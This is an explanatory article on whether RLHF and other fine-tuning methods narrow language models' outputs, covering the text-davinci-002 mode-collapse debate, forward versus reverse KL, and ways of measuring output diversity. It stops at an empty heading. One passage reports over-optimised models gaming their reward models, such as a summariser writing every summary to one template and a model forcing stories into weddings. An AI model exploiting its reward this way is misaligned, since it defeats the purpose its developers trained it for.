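# Do fine-tuning methods other than RLHF make language models mode-seeking?

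## How language models are fine-tuned, and how the question arose

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it in shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, until it follows instructions and answers questions. The best known fine-tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. After RLHF, models often give a narrower range of answers than before. A common explanation is that RLHF is "mode-seeking", meaning roughly that its objective favours a few highly probable answers at the expense of the rest. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether that explanation is right and whether other fine-tuning methods narrow a model's answers just as much.

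### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

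p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all complete responses to it. A mode of the distribution is a response, or a cluster of responses with the same meaning, that is more probable than its alternatives.

Users can change the probabilities before a token is drawn with a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at T = 0.5, and about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 at T = 2. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches zero the software always picks the top token. Users can therefore make any model repetitive by lowering the temperature, but the dispute about fine-tuning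 concerns the probabilities that training itself leaves in the model.

### The training methods

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

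Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but different text. The developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or taken from other models, and trains the base model to predict those responses.

A reward model is a second network that scores responses. Labellers compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred response a higher score.

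RLHF usually starts from the SFT model. It repeatedly samples responses to prompts, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the probabilities. Most versions also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from the SFT model, which serves as the reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and depends on the order in which the two are compared.

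Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model on stored pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the model's weights. A developer can then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, a procedure called rejection sampling.

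In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the model's output, for example by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lambert and his colleagues on the Tülu 3 project coined the name in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the method famous soon after.

Commercial models usually go through several of these stages in turn. If a finished chatbot is less varied than its base model, researchers can't tell from that comparison alone which stage reduced the variety. This ambiguity caused most of the early confusion.

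### The case of text-davinci-002

People began applying the term "mode collapse" to language models largely because of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who writes as Janus. The post is dated 8 November 2022 on the website of Conjecture, the AI safety company where Janus did the work. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often ended up producing the same few pictures. Janus used it to describe drastic biases towards particular completions and patterns. The evidence came from comparing text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI offered through its API, with davinci, the original GPT-3. The post's first title ended with "due to RLHF".

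Some of the examples were canned answers. When asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same paragraph every time, saying that there is no one answer and that each individual must decide. Most tokens had an extremely high probability, often above 99%. The model answered many other odd questions with the same template. Janus first suspected overfitting. The fine-tuning data might have contained many tactful replies to controversial questions, and the model might have matched "Are bugs real?" to that pattern.

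Two further observations made this seem too simple. In the first, Janus prompted for a "greentext", a clipped first-person story in the style of the forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer acting for Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, the narrator left the building almost at once. Such stories were probably rare in OpenAI's fine-tuning data. In the second, the prompt requested a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer varied, usually among 97, 33 and 42, and had a probability of about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, text-davinci-002 leaned towards the highest face. When the prompt was laid out as a session in the programming language Python, its distribution was fairly flat again, and flatter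 than davinci's.

Fine-tuning might simply have lowered the model's effective temperature, so Janus tested this by raising the sampling temperature. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the samples still followed the template at first, but soon became incoherent. The incoherence is unsurprising given how temperature works. Suppose one token has 99% of the probability and the remaining 1% is spread evenly across 10,000 others. At T = 1.9 the favoured token's probability drops to about one in eight, and the rest is shared among the 10,000 others, few of which make sense.

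Janus also edited the middle of a completion and let the model continue. The new text fit the edit for a sentence or two, then returned to nearly the same ending, sometimes word for word. Janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperature. This is harder to explain as a change of temperature, but the examples were hand-picked and nobody counted how often it happened.

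RLHF seemed a likely cause. Next-token prediction penalises a model for confidence that the data do not support, so the model should keep its probability spread out wherever the text could continue in several ways. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores and, without some added term, does not reward variety. Janus also reported two cases involving actual RLHF. In one, OpenAI researchers had over-optimised a summarising model against its reward model, and it ended up writing every summary to one template, misspellings included. The other came by word of mouth from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A model there, accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, steered every story it was given into a wedding party, in at least one case by inserting a section break and starting a new story. Both models had been trained well past the point where more training helped, so they are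 weak evidence about RLHF as companies normally apply it.

The central attribution to RLHF proved wrong within two weeks, when Janus reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had presented RLHF as the core technique behind its InstructGPT models, but a footnote disclosed that the versions on sale came from a "similar but slightly different" method. Commenters on the update then pointed to a new index of models from OpenAI, which called the method FeedME. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use PPO with a reward model for the successor, text-davinci-003, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains.

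The most discussed example of collapse "due to RLHF" came from a kind of supervised fine-tuning, though RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. A commenter asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, which models had written the top-rated outputs. He answered that they were a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". OpenAI never said how it had trained those earlier models, but if some had gone through RLHF and already had the fixed habits, fine-tuning on their outputs would have copied the habits.

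### The follow-up and the objections to it

In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which set three models side by side. They were code-davinci-002 as the base, text-davinci-002 as the model with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 as the model with RLHF. The first version of the post had used davinci as the base, until readers pointed out that both tuned models descend from code-davinci-002. (Janus had suspected as much, and had found that the two base models gave similar random numbers.)

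They measured the entropy of the next token. Entropy is low when a distribution puts most of its probability on a few outcomes and high when it spreads probability evenly. A uniform choice among the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If 97 has a probability of 70% and the other hundred integers share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.9 bits.

Two of the four prompts, a plain question and a chat with an assistant, came from Janus's post. The other two were new and imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random integer. Text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97, and the base model did not consistently have higher entropy across the four prompts. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, but the comparison is weaker because text-davinci-002 seemed not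 to reply with a number in the range. Text-davinci-002 did appear to collapse on Janus's two prompts. The researchers concluded that collapse showed up more in text-davinci-002, the supervised model, than in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, and said they knew of no strong argument why RLHF should be worse.

They did offer an argument for the reverse. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, and if the KL divergence between two distributions is small enough, their entropies must be close. They conceded in a footnote that the constants in this bound may be too large for the bound to matter in practice. The argument also depends on how strong the developer makes the penalty, and the penalty only keeps the model close to its reference, which is often an SFT model that may already produce a narrow range of outputs.

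They also went back to the greentext and found that davinci behaved much like text-davinci-002. In six of ten completions somebody left within a few lines, and three of the other four repeated endlessly. But they sampled at temperature 0.3, which narrows any model's output distribution, so the result is only weak evidence about davinci's distribution at temperature 1.

The post is a useful test of the original claim, and the researchers were open about its limits. All five number prompts ask for a single integer. OpenAI's interface did not return probabilities for every token, so the entropies had wide bounds. OpenAI had also disclosed little about how any of the three models was trained. The researchers used text-davinci-003 to argue that outputs from RLHF models probably did not cause text-davinci-002's narrowing, but text-davinci-003 came out later, so its behaviour is weak evidence about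 whichever earlier models supplied the rated samples. Outsiders had little time to extend the comparison, because OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 at about that time.

The most serious criticism in the comments was of the entropy measure. One commenter, who had spent many hours writing poetry with these models, ranked davinci as the most varied, text-davinci-002 next and text-davinci-003 as by far the most rigid, though he had used code-davinci-002 too little to judge it. He found that text-davinci-002 could easily change subject and verse form, while everything from text-davinci-003 read like a greeting card. He argued that the entropy figures didn't reflect this difference because next-token entropy measures only one step at a time. In the wedding-party case, the model may have had plenty of freedom over each word and still ended up at a wedding.

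A model's outputs can have no dominant mode when counted as strings but exactly one when counted by meaning. Suppose a model writes a story that always ends in a wedding and has ten places where it chooses independently between two equally likely synonyms. It can produce 1,024 different texts, each with a probability just under 0.1%. The entropy over texts is 10 bits, but the entropy over endings is zero.

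The post's author agreed that this was hard to measure and said that an attempt had already failed. The attempt used a second OpenAI model to turn completions into vectors, in the hope that similar texts would be close together, but the model placed completions that read alike far apart. The exchange ended without a measurement that both sides accepted.

### Calibration in GPT-4 and after

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 just as the follow-up appeared, and the Conjecture researchers added a note about it. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability should be correct. According to the report, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after the later training, which included RLHF. The researchers accepted this as a case of an RLHF model having lower entropy, although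 it went against the general argument of their post. But the comparison covers all of the later training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. A model that is overconfident on exam questions could also, in principle, still write varied stories.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a later paper, compares the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and then DPO. It measures calibration over meanings, so answers that say the same thing in different words count as one. The base and SFT models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed explanation is that next-token prediction uses a proper loss, which a model minimises on average only by giving the true probabilities, while the DPO loss is not proper. The result is evidence against concluding from text-davinci-002 that supervised fine-tuning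 by itself ruins a model's probabilities. However, the experiment covers only one lineage, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new objective.

### Why the range of answers matters

Developers want some narrowing, because a question with one correct answer doesn't call for varied replies. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, a good assistant says "probably" every time it is asked, rather than "yes" seven times out of ten and "no" the other three.

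Variation between attempts is useful in repeated sampling. Developers often draw many attempts at a hard problem and keep one that passes a check. A model that solves each problem in a set with probability 0.2, independently on each attempt, will solve about 89% of them at least once in ten tries. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has the same success rate on a single try, but it will still solve only 20% of them in ten.

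Creative work suffers more visibly. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay that blames both instruction tuning and RLHF, describes prose that all starts to sound the same and models that will not write a poem without rhymes. On questions where people disagree, a model that has settled on one answer does not show how opinion was divided. OpenAI warned in 2022 that aligning a model to the average labeller may be undesirable, for instance when a text particularly affects a minority group whose preferences should carry more weight.

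### Three candidate causes

The debate over text-davinci-002 conflated three things that can each narrow a model's outputs. The first is the training objective, which may be highest when the model concentrates on few outputs, however good the data and however long the run. The second is the data. Top-rated samples from earlier fine-tuned models may already be alike, and a model that imitates them faithfully will be narrow under any objective. Labellers who reliably prefer one style have a similar effect through the reward model. The third is how optimisation proceeds, including how long training runs, how large its steps are and which responses it happens to sample and reinforce early on. Two runs with the same objective and data can produce different models, and the point at which training stopped may have shaped the over-optimised wedding-party model as much as its objective did.

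Text-davinci-002 differed from its base model in its training data and in how long and how intensively OpenAI had trained it, but outsiders could not inspect the data or the training details. As far as anyone outside the company could tell, its objective was still ordinary next-token prediction.

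## What mode-seeking means

Textbooks classify next-token prediction as the opposite of a mode-seeking method, yet text-davinci-002, which was trained with it, gave narrow answers. The puzzle is partly about terminology. "Mode-seeking" was originally a technical term for what can happen when a simple distribution is used to approximate a complicated one, but people who write about language models now use it for at least four different things.

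### Forward and reverse KL

Suppose training aims at a target distribution P over responses, and the model's output distribution is Q. There are two KL divergences between them, depending on the order:

forward KL: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)]

reverse KL: KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · log[Q(y) / P(y)]

The sums run over all responses y. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

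Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the target, so it is large when the model almost never produces some of the target's responses. Reverse KL weights each response by its probability under the model, so it is large when the model often produces responses that are very unlikely under the target.

A target distribution over four outputs with probabilities (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49) has two modes, the first output and the last. Suppose the model can only put 0.97 on the first output and 0.01 on each of the others, or put 0.25 on all four.

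| Model | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Uniform (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Minimising reverse KL gives the concentrated model, which almost never produces the last output. Minimising forward KL gives the uniform model, which covers both modes but produces one of the two middle outputs half the time, even though their combined probability under the target is only 2%.

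Reverse KL is called mode-seeking or exclusive, and forward KL is called mass-covering or inclusive (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) derives the solutions for two equal humps. The forward KL solution is centered halfway between them and has the variance of the whole target, so if the humps are far apart, it peaks where the target has little probability. Each reverse KL solution sits on one hump, is about as wide as that hump, and misses the other.

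Reverse KL penalizes a model for dropping modes, but much less than forward KL does. An output that the model never produces adds nothing to the reverse KL sum, but the missing probability moves to other outputs and makes their terms larger. If a model keeps one part of the target in the right proportions and drops the rest, the reverse KL is −ln s, where s is the total probability of that part under the target. Dropping one of two equal modes therefore gives a reverse KL of about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. Popular versions of the contrast often overstate it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, says that under reverse KL a policy "can collapse to a single mode without penalty".

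### The condition that people forget

Neither model in the table matches the target. If the developer could also choose a model that does, (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49), both divergences would be zero for that model, so minimizing either one would select it and preserve both modes.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show this with two simulations in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When they fitted a bell curve, which has only a centre and a width to adjust, minimising reverse KL placed it on one mode, while minimising forward KL spread it out. When they fitted a categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for every outcome, minimising either divergence roughly recovered the target. They write that the familiar intuitions hold when the model is not expressive enough and the best available fit still leaves a KL above zero. *On-Policy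 Distillation of Language Models* (2023) had already included this qualification, with the words "with capacity mismatch" in the caption of the two-hump picture. People often leave it out when they repeat the result.

Even a rigid model doesn't always lose a mode under reverse KL. If the two middle probabilities in the example are raised from 0.01 to 0.05, so that the target is (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45), the reverse KL is about 0.67 for the same concentrated model and about 0.51 for the uniform one. Minimizing reverse KL therefore selects the uniform model, although it is called mode-seeking. The middle outcomes are now probable enough in the target that spreading probability over all four outcomes gives a lower divergence than dropping a mode.

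Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, ran into the same thing with a bell curve and two humps, and saw it as a defect, since they wanted a model that avoids the valley. Their explanation starts from splitting reverse KL into two terms:

KL(Q‖P) = −E_Q[log P(y)] − entropy(Q)

Here E_Q means the average over responses sampled from the model. The first term is small when the model's outputs are probable under the target. Subtracting the entropy counteracts this by giving a spread-out model a better score. Omura and colleagues weakened the entropy term by multiplying it by a number α below 1. At α = 0.6, their bell curve moved onto one hump, and in the four-output example with the shallow valley, the concentrated model again scores better, 0.74 to 1.07 (lower is better).

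But the altered quantity is no longer a divergence, as they note, because it isn't zero when the model equals the target. With α below 1, even a perfectly flexible model ends up narrower than P, because its best distribution is proportional to P raised to the power 1/α. Sampling whole responses from P at temperature α would give the same distribution. A model trained with a formula that looks like reverse KL can therefore end up narrow either because it is too rigid to fit the target or because the formula's optimum is narrower than the intended target.

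### How flexible a language model is

For a single prompt, a large language model can set almost any probabilities for the next token at each step, so it can represent almost any distribution over whole responses. Unlike a bell curve, which has only one peak, this distribution can have several. But the same weights serve every prompt, so a change that improves the fit in one context can worsen it in another.

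*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) studies this with a toy model. Each context has a fixed random vector of 128 numbers, and a shared matrix of 8,192 weights turns that vector into probabilities for 64 possible next tokens. With 2,048 contexts, there are about 129,000 independent target probabilities, too many for the model to match. With few enough contexts, the model ended with nearly the target's entropy under either divergence. With more contexts, forward KL left it with more entropy than the target, and reverse KL left it with less. With even more contexts, or with a very diffuse target, reverse KL also left it with more entropy than the target, for the same reason that it selected the uniform model over the shallow valley.

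They also proved that when a model is already close to the target in every context, training with either divergence moves its weights in the same direction, to a first approximation. The choice between them therefore matters only if the model can't represent the target or starts far from it.

Real language models meet one or both of those conditions often enough for the direction of the KL divergence to matter. The evidence comes from distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman used mathematics problems to distill instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. For every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. The choice of divergence had two to three times as much effect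 as the choice of text. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent.

*Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) seems to report the contrary, that neither mode-seeking nor its opposite appears when language models are distilled. This claim is about the end of training, since forward and reverse KL divergence have the same optimum and converge after enough passes through the data. The paper adds that developers seldom train for that long. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the two divergences are equivalent only if the student has enough capacity and is optimised to the global optimum, and that both conditions are rare in practice. The first paper already concedes much of this, so the two disagree less than their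 abstracts suggest.

It is less clear how much of this applies to RLHF. A tiny student copying a bigger teacher is close to the worst case for capacity. In RLHF the model starts as a copy of its reference model, so it should be able to represent a mild adjustment of the reference. A strong reward can still put the target far from the starting point, and two objectives with the same optimum can then produce quite different models if the developer stops training before reaching it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) says that mode-seeking is most apparent when the model can't represent the target, but also that reverse KL moves probability more efficiently.

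### The argument from opposite divergences

The best-known theoretical argument for blaming RLHF is that pretraining minimises one KL divergence and RLHF minimises the other. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use language models safely as predictors. They compare a human distribution H with a model distribution M. Pretraining minimises KL(H‖M), so the model must give a reasonable probability to everything people say, but nothing directly stops it from saying things no person would. If human approval measures how probable a response is under H, then RLHF minimises KL(M‖H). The model should then say only things people find plausible, but it may leave out some of what people would say. The paper adds that this difference disappears in the limit.

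The half about pretraining is correct, as long as H means the distribution of the training text and not of humanity. Zucchet and Linderman confirm this by showing that a model trained to convergence on next-token prediction has an average entropy equal to its loss on the training data. That loss is the entropy of the text plus the remaining forward KL. Checkpoints of the open OLMo 2 models fit this result closely. The larger models had lower loss and lower entropy, so at least the smaller ones must have spread their probability more widely than the text's distribution does.

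The half about RLHF has a gap in it. Written out as before,

KL(M‖H) = −E_M[log H(y)] − entropy(M)

If approval is log H(y), a model that maximises approval minimises only the first of these two terms. Suppose 60% of people would answer a question with "tea" and 40% with "coffee". A model that always answers "tea" has an average log H of −0.51, and a model that matches the human split has −0.67, so always answering "tea" scores higher on approval alone. Adding entropy reverses the order. The model that always answers "tea" has zero entropy and stays at −0.51, while the matching model has an entropy of 0.67, which brings its total to exactly zero, the highest possible value.

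So the argument's conclusion is either too strong or too weak, depending on whether the objective includes the entropy term. Without it, the objective is maximised by putting all probability on the single best output, however flexible the model is, which is a stronger tendency than mode-seeking. The objective is reverse KL if the term is included, but a flexible model that optimises it fully will reproduce the human distribution without narrowing it.

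Actual RLHF usually falls between these cases. The penalty for leaving the reference model is a reverse KL, so it adds an entropy term of strength β, but it also pulls the model towards the reference rather than towards H. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its reverse KL objective has an extra entropy bonus that standard RLHF lacks, and the bonus flattens the reference distribution before the reward reshapes it.

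Approval may also be nothing like log H. A labeller who compares two answers judges which is better, so a brilliant answer that almost nobody would have written can win every comparison. Hubinger and his colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest that developers who want a predictable result could ask people for the probability that an output has some property, which ordinary preference labels don't provide, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

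They also describe mode collapse as a model finding one policy with high reward and getting stuck there, without exploring others that may be equally good. This is a claim about the course of optimisation, and it could be true even when the objective scores all the alternatives equally. It therefore needs separate evidence from the claim about KL.

Unusually, they think that narrowing might be desirable, and count it as an argument for RLHF. Their plan depends on having a model predict what humans would say, and a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce text that no human would, which they consider a potentially serious problem. In the four-output example, this is a reason to avoid the two middle outputs, but not to give up the last one, which is as typical of the target as the first. Reverse KL with a rigid model avoids the middle outputs and also gives up the last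 one, which may be why the two effects are easy to confuse.

Lambert uses the same two divergences to argue that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it knew than supervised fine-tuning does. One might expect the opposite if supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. In his picture, the model starts with an "old" mode for its prior knowledge and a "new" one for the task. Minimising reverse KL can shift the new mode towards the target and leave the old one alone, while minimising forward KL stretches the model to cover the target and takes probability from the old mode. This argument and the previous one could both be right, because a model can keep its old skills across many kinds of prompt and still give one stock answer to each. Even so, the label "mode-seeking" alone is not a safe basis for predicting a model's behaviour.

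### Four claims under one name

Calling a fine-tuning method mode-seeking can mean several things, none of which implies the others. It can be a claim about the divergence the method minimises. It can mean that the method's target distribution is peaked, with nearly all the probability on a few outputs. It can mean sharpening, where the fine-tuned model concentrates on what its starting model already favoured. Or it can mean that the model's answers are less varied than those of some human population.

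Minimising a mode-seeking divergence doesn't necessarily narrow a model's outputs. If the target distribution gives two good answers equal probability and the model can represent both, minimising reverse KL leads the model to produce both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum of reward maximisation with a reverse KL penalty can also have several modes, depending on the rewards and on β.

A peaked target distribution narrows a model under any divergence. Next-token prediction minimizes forward KL, the mass-covering divergence, but a model fine-tuned this way on a thousand copies of one reply to "Are bugs real?" will still learn to give only that reply to the question, because the target has no mass on any other.

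A model can also become concentrated without sharpening. When asked for a random number, davinci slightly favoured 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. OpenAI's training moved probability onto an answer that wasn't the base model's most likely one, which no adjustment of the base model's temperature could have done.

Sharpening can even bring a model's answers closer to people's. For example, if 90% of a population would answer yes to a question and a poorly informed base model says yes 60% of the time, fine-tuning that raises the model's rate to 85% sharpens it considerably but still leaves it less concentrated than the population. If the population were evenly split, the same change would move the model further from it. Whether a model is too narrow therefore depends on which people it should resemble, and neither the training objective nor the base model determines that.

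### The most probable string and the most common meaning

The word "mode" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the most probable string or the most probable meaning. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "No" 10% of the time and with each of ninety different sentences that mean yes 1% of the time. The most probable string is "No", but the most probable meaning is yes, at 90%.

Sharpening the distribution over strings can then change which answer is more likely. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses squares every probability and rescales the results. Before rescaling, "No" goes from 0.10 to 0.01, and the ninety sentences together go from 0.90 to 0.009. After rescaling, the probability of "No" is about 53%. Sharpening has moved probability toward the most likely string and away from the answer that was originally most likely.

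Training normally uses KL divergence over strings, which doesn't account for which strings are paraphrases. A model that loses half of its equally likely ways of saying yes has the same reverse KL, 0.69 nats, as a model that loses one of two equally common opinions. Grouping strings by meaning can never increase a KL divergence, so a small value over strings guarantees a small value over meanings, but a large value over strings may reflect only a change of style.

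Real training can also make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied, so measuring only wording can be misleading. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, and scored its creative answers before and after. A measure of variety in short word sequences rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The fall is about three times the standard error of either figure, but the number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed.

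## Measuring and comparing output distributions

GX-Chen and colleagues' two measures moved in opposite directions because they counted different things, and neither was wrong. Researchers measure variety in many ways, and the result of comparing two fine-tuning methods can depend on the measure, the prompt format and what the models are compared with.

### Measures computed from probabilities

Token entropy, the measure in the Conjecture follow-up, has this formula for a prompt x and the text so far:

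Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Token entropy takes little extra computation because the model already computes these probabilities. However, it describes only one generation step, a weakness seen in the argument over text-davinci-003.

The entropy of whole responses is the average, over responses sampled from the model, of the token entropies added up along each response:

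H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) · log p(y | x) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N]

Nobody can list every possible response, but the right-hand side needs only samples. Longer responses have more entropy simply because they have more steps. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, therefore divide by the length N and undo the logarithm:

branching factor = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

A branching factor of 3 means that the model's next-token distribution is, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among three tokens.

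Averaging the branching factor over steps hides how much each choice matters. Suppose one model tells either of two completely different stories, each 100 tokens long and always in the same words. Another model always tells the same wedding story in 100 tokens, with ten free choices between two synonyms. The model with two stories has a branching factor of about 1.007, and the model with one story has about 1.07.

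Collision probability is the chance that two independent samples are the same. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it and two quantities derived from it:

collision probability: C = Σ p(y)²

effective choices: 1 / C

collision ratio: R = C(model) / C(comparison)

If people give three answers with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, equivalent to about 2.6 equally likely choices. For a model with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), C is 0.815, or about 1.2 choices. The collision ratio is 0.815/0.38, or about 2.1, so the model repeats itself roughly twice as often as people repeat each other. A ratio below 1 would mean the model's answers were more varied than people's.

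Collision probability squares each answer's probability, so rare answers count for very little. If a model gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over a thousand alternatives, it has about 4 effective choices by collision probability, but about 63 by the exponential of its entropy. Fine-tuning that removed most of those thousand alternatives would hardly change the collision-based figure.

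Two long texts are almost never identical, so exact collisions are useless for stories or essays. For these, Skobelev and his colleagues give each pair of texts a similarity score between 0 and 1 and average it over pairs. The result depends on the score. In the wedding example, the exact collision probability is 1 in 1,024, but a score that compares only endings averages 1. Skobelev and his colleagues accept that their conclusions are specific to the measures they used.

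### Measures computed from samples

Most other measures need only the text of several responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses four of them side by side.

The simplest kind counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The plain version divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, but this share falls as texts get longer, because any long text reuses words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by dividing by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce:

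EAD = U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴸ])

Here U is the number of distinct n-grams, L is the total number of n-grams, and V is the vocabulary size. EAD counts a paraphrase as new material, and random words score very high on it.

Sentence-embedding distance is meant to measure meaning. A separate neural network turns each response into a vector e, and the score is the average distance over all pairs of responses to a prompt:

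D = average over pairs of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

This score can detect only differences that the embedding network represents. The Conjecture researcher's failed attempt in 2023 ran into this limit. Embeddings have improved since, but topic still tends to affect them more than plot or tone does.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different responses there are. Researchers put the similarities among n samples into a table, divide by n, compute the table's eigenvalues λ and take the exponential of their entropy:

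Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 when all the samples are identical and n, the number of samples, when they have nothing in common. It can distinguish sets of samples that have the same average distance. For example, if eight of sixteen stories are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated one, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. Sixteen different stories, each at a distance of 0.53 from every other, have the same average distance but a Vendi score of about 7.7.

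Contradiction scores come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a simple version, a pair of responses gets +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neither and −1 for an implication. This detects the difference between "yes" and "no", which embeddings can place close together. But as Karouzos and colleagues point out, a high score can mean either that the model's responses cover several views or that the model is incoherent.

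The measures can give opposite results. On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that one fine-tuned model had a higher EAD than its base model (0.80 against 0.23) but a lower embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54).

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng propose a newer method that uses a base model's token probabilities instead of embeddings. They give the model the responses one after another and measure how surprising each one is given the earlier ones. If the responses follow a pattern, the model should detect it and assign higher probabilities to later responses.

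### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

All these measures can be applied to several responses to one prompt, which gives per-input diversity, or to responses to different prompts, which gives cross-input diversity. A model that always picks its top token has no per-input diversity, but its responses to different prompts may all differ. If a model instead uses the same ten story plots for every prompt, its responses can look varied on each prompt but repetitive across prompts.

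Chatbot users mostly see one response per prompt, so they may not notice repetition across responses until they compare theirs with other users'. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of the same 11 words (names, places and professions) appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Only about 4% of the stories in the fine-tuning data for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 contained any of these words, so simple copying from that data doesn't explain the pattern.

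### Correct answers and acceptable answers

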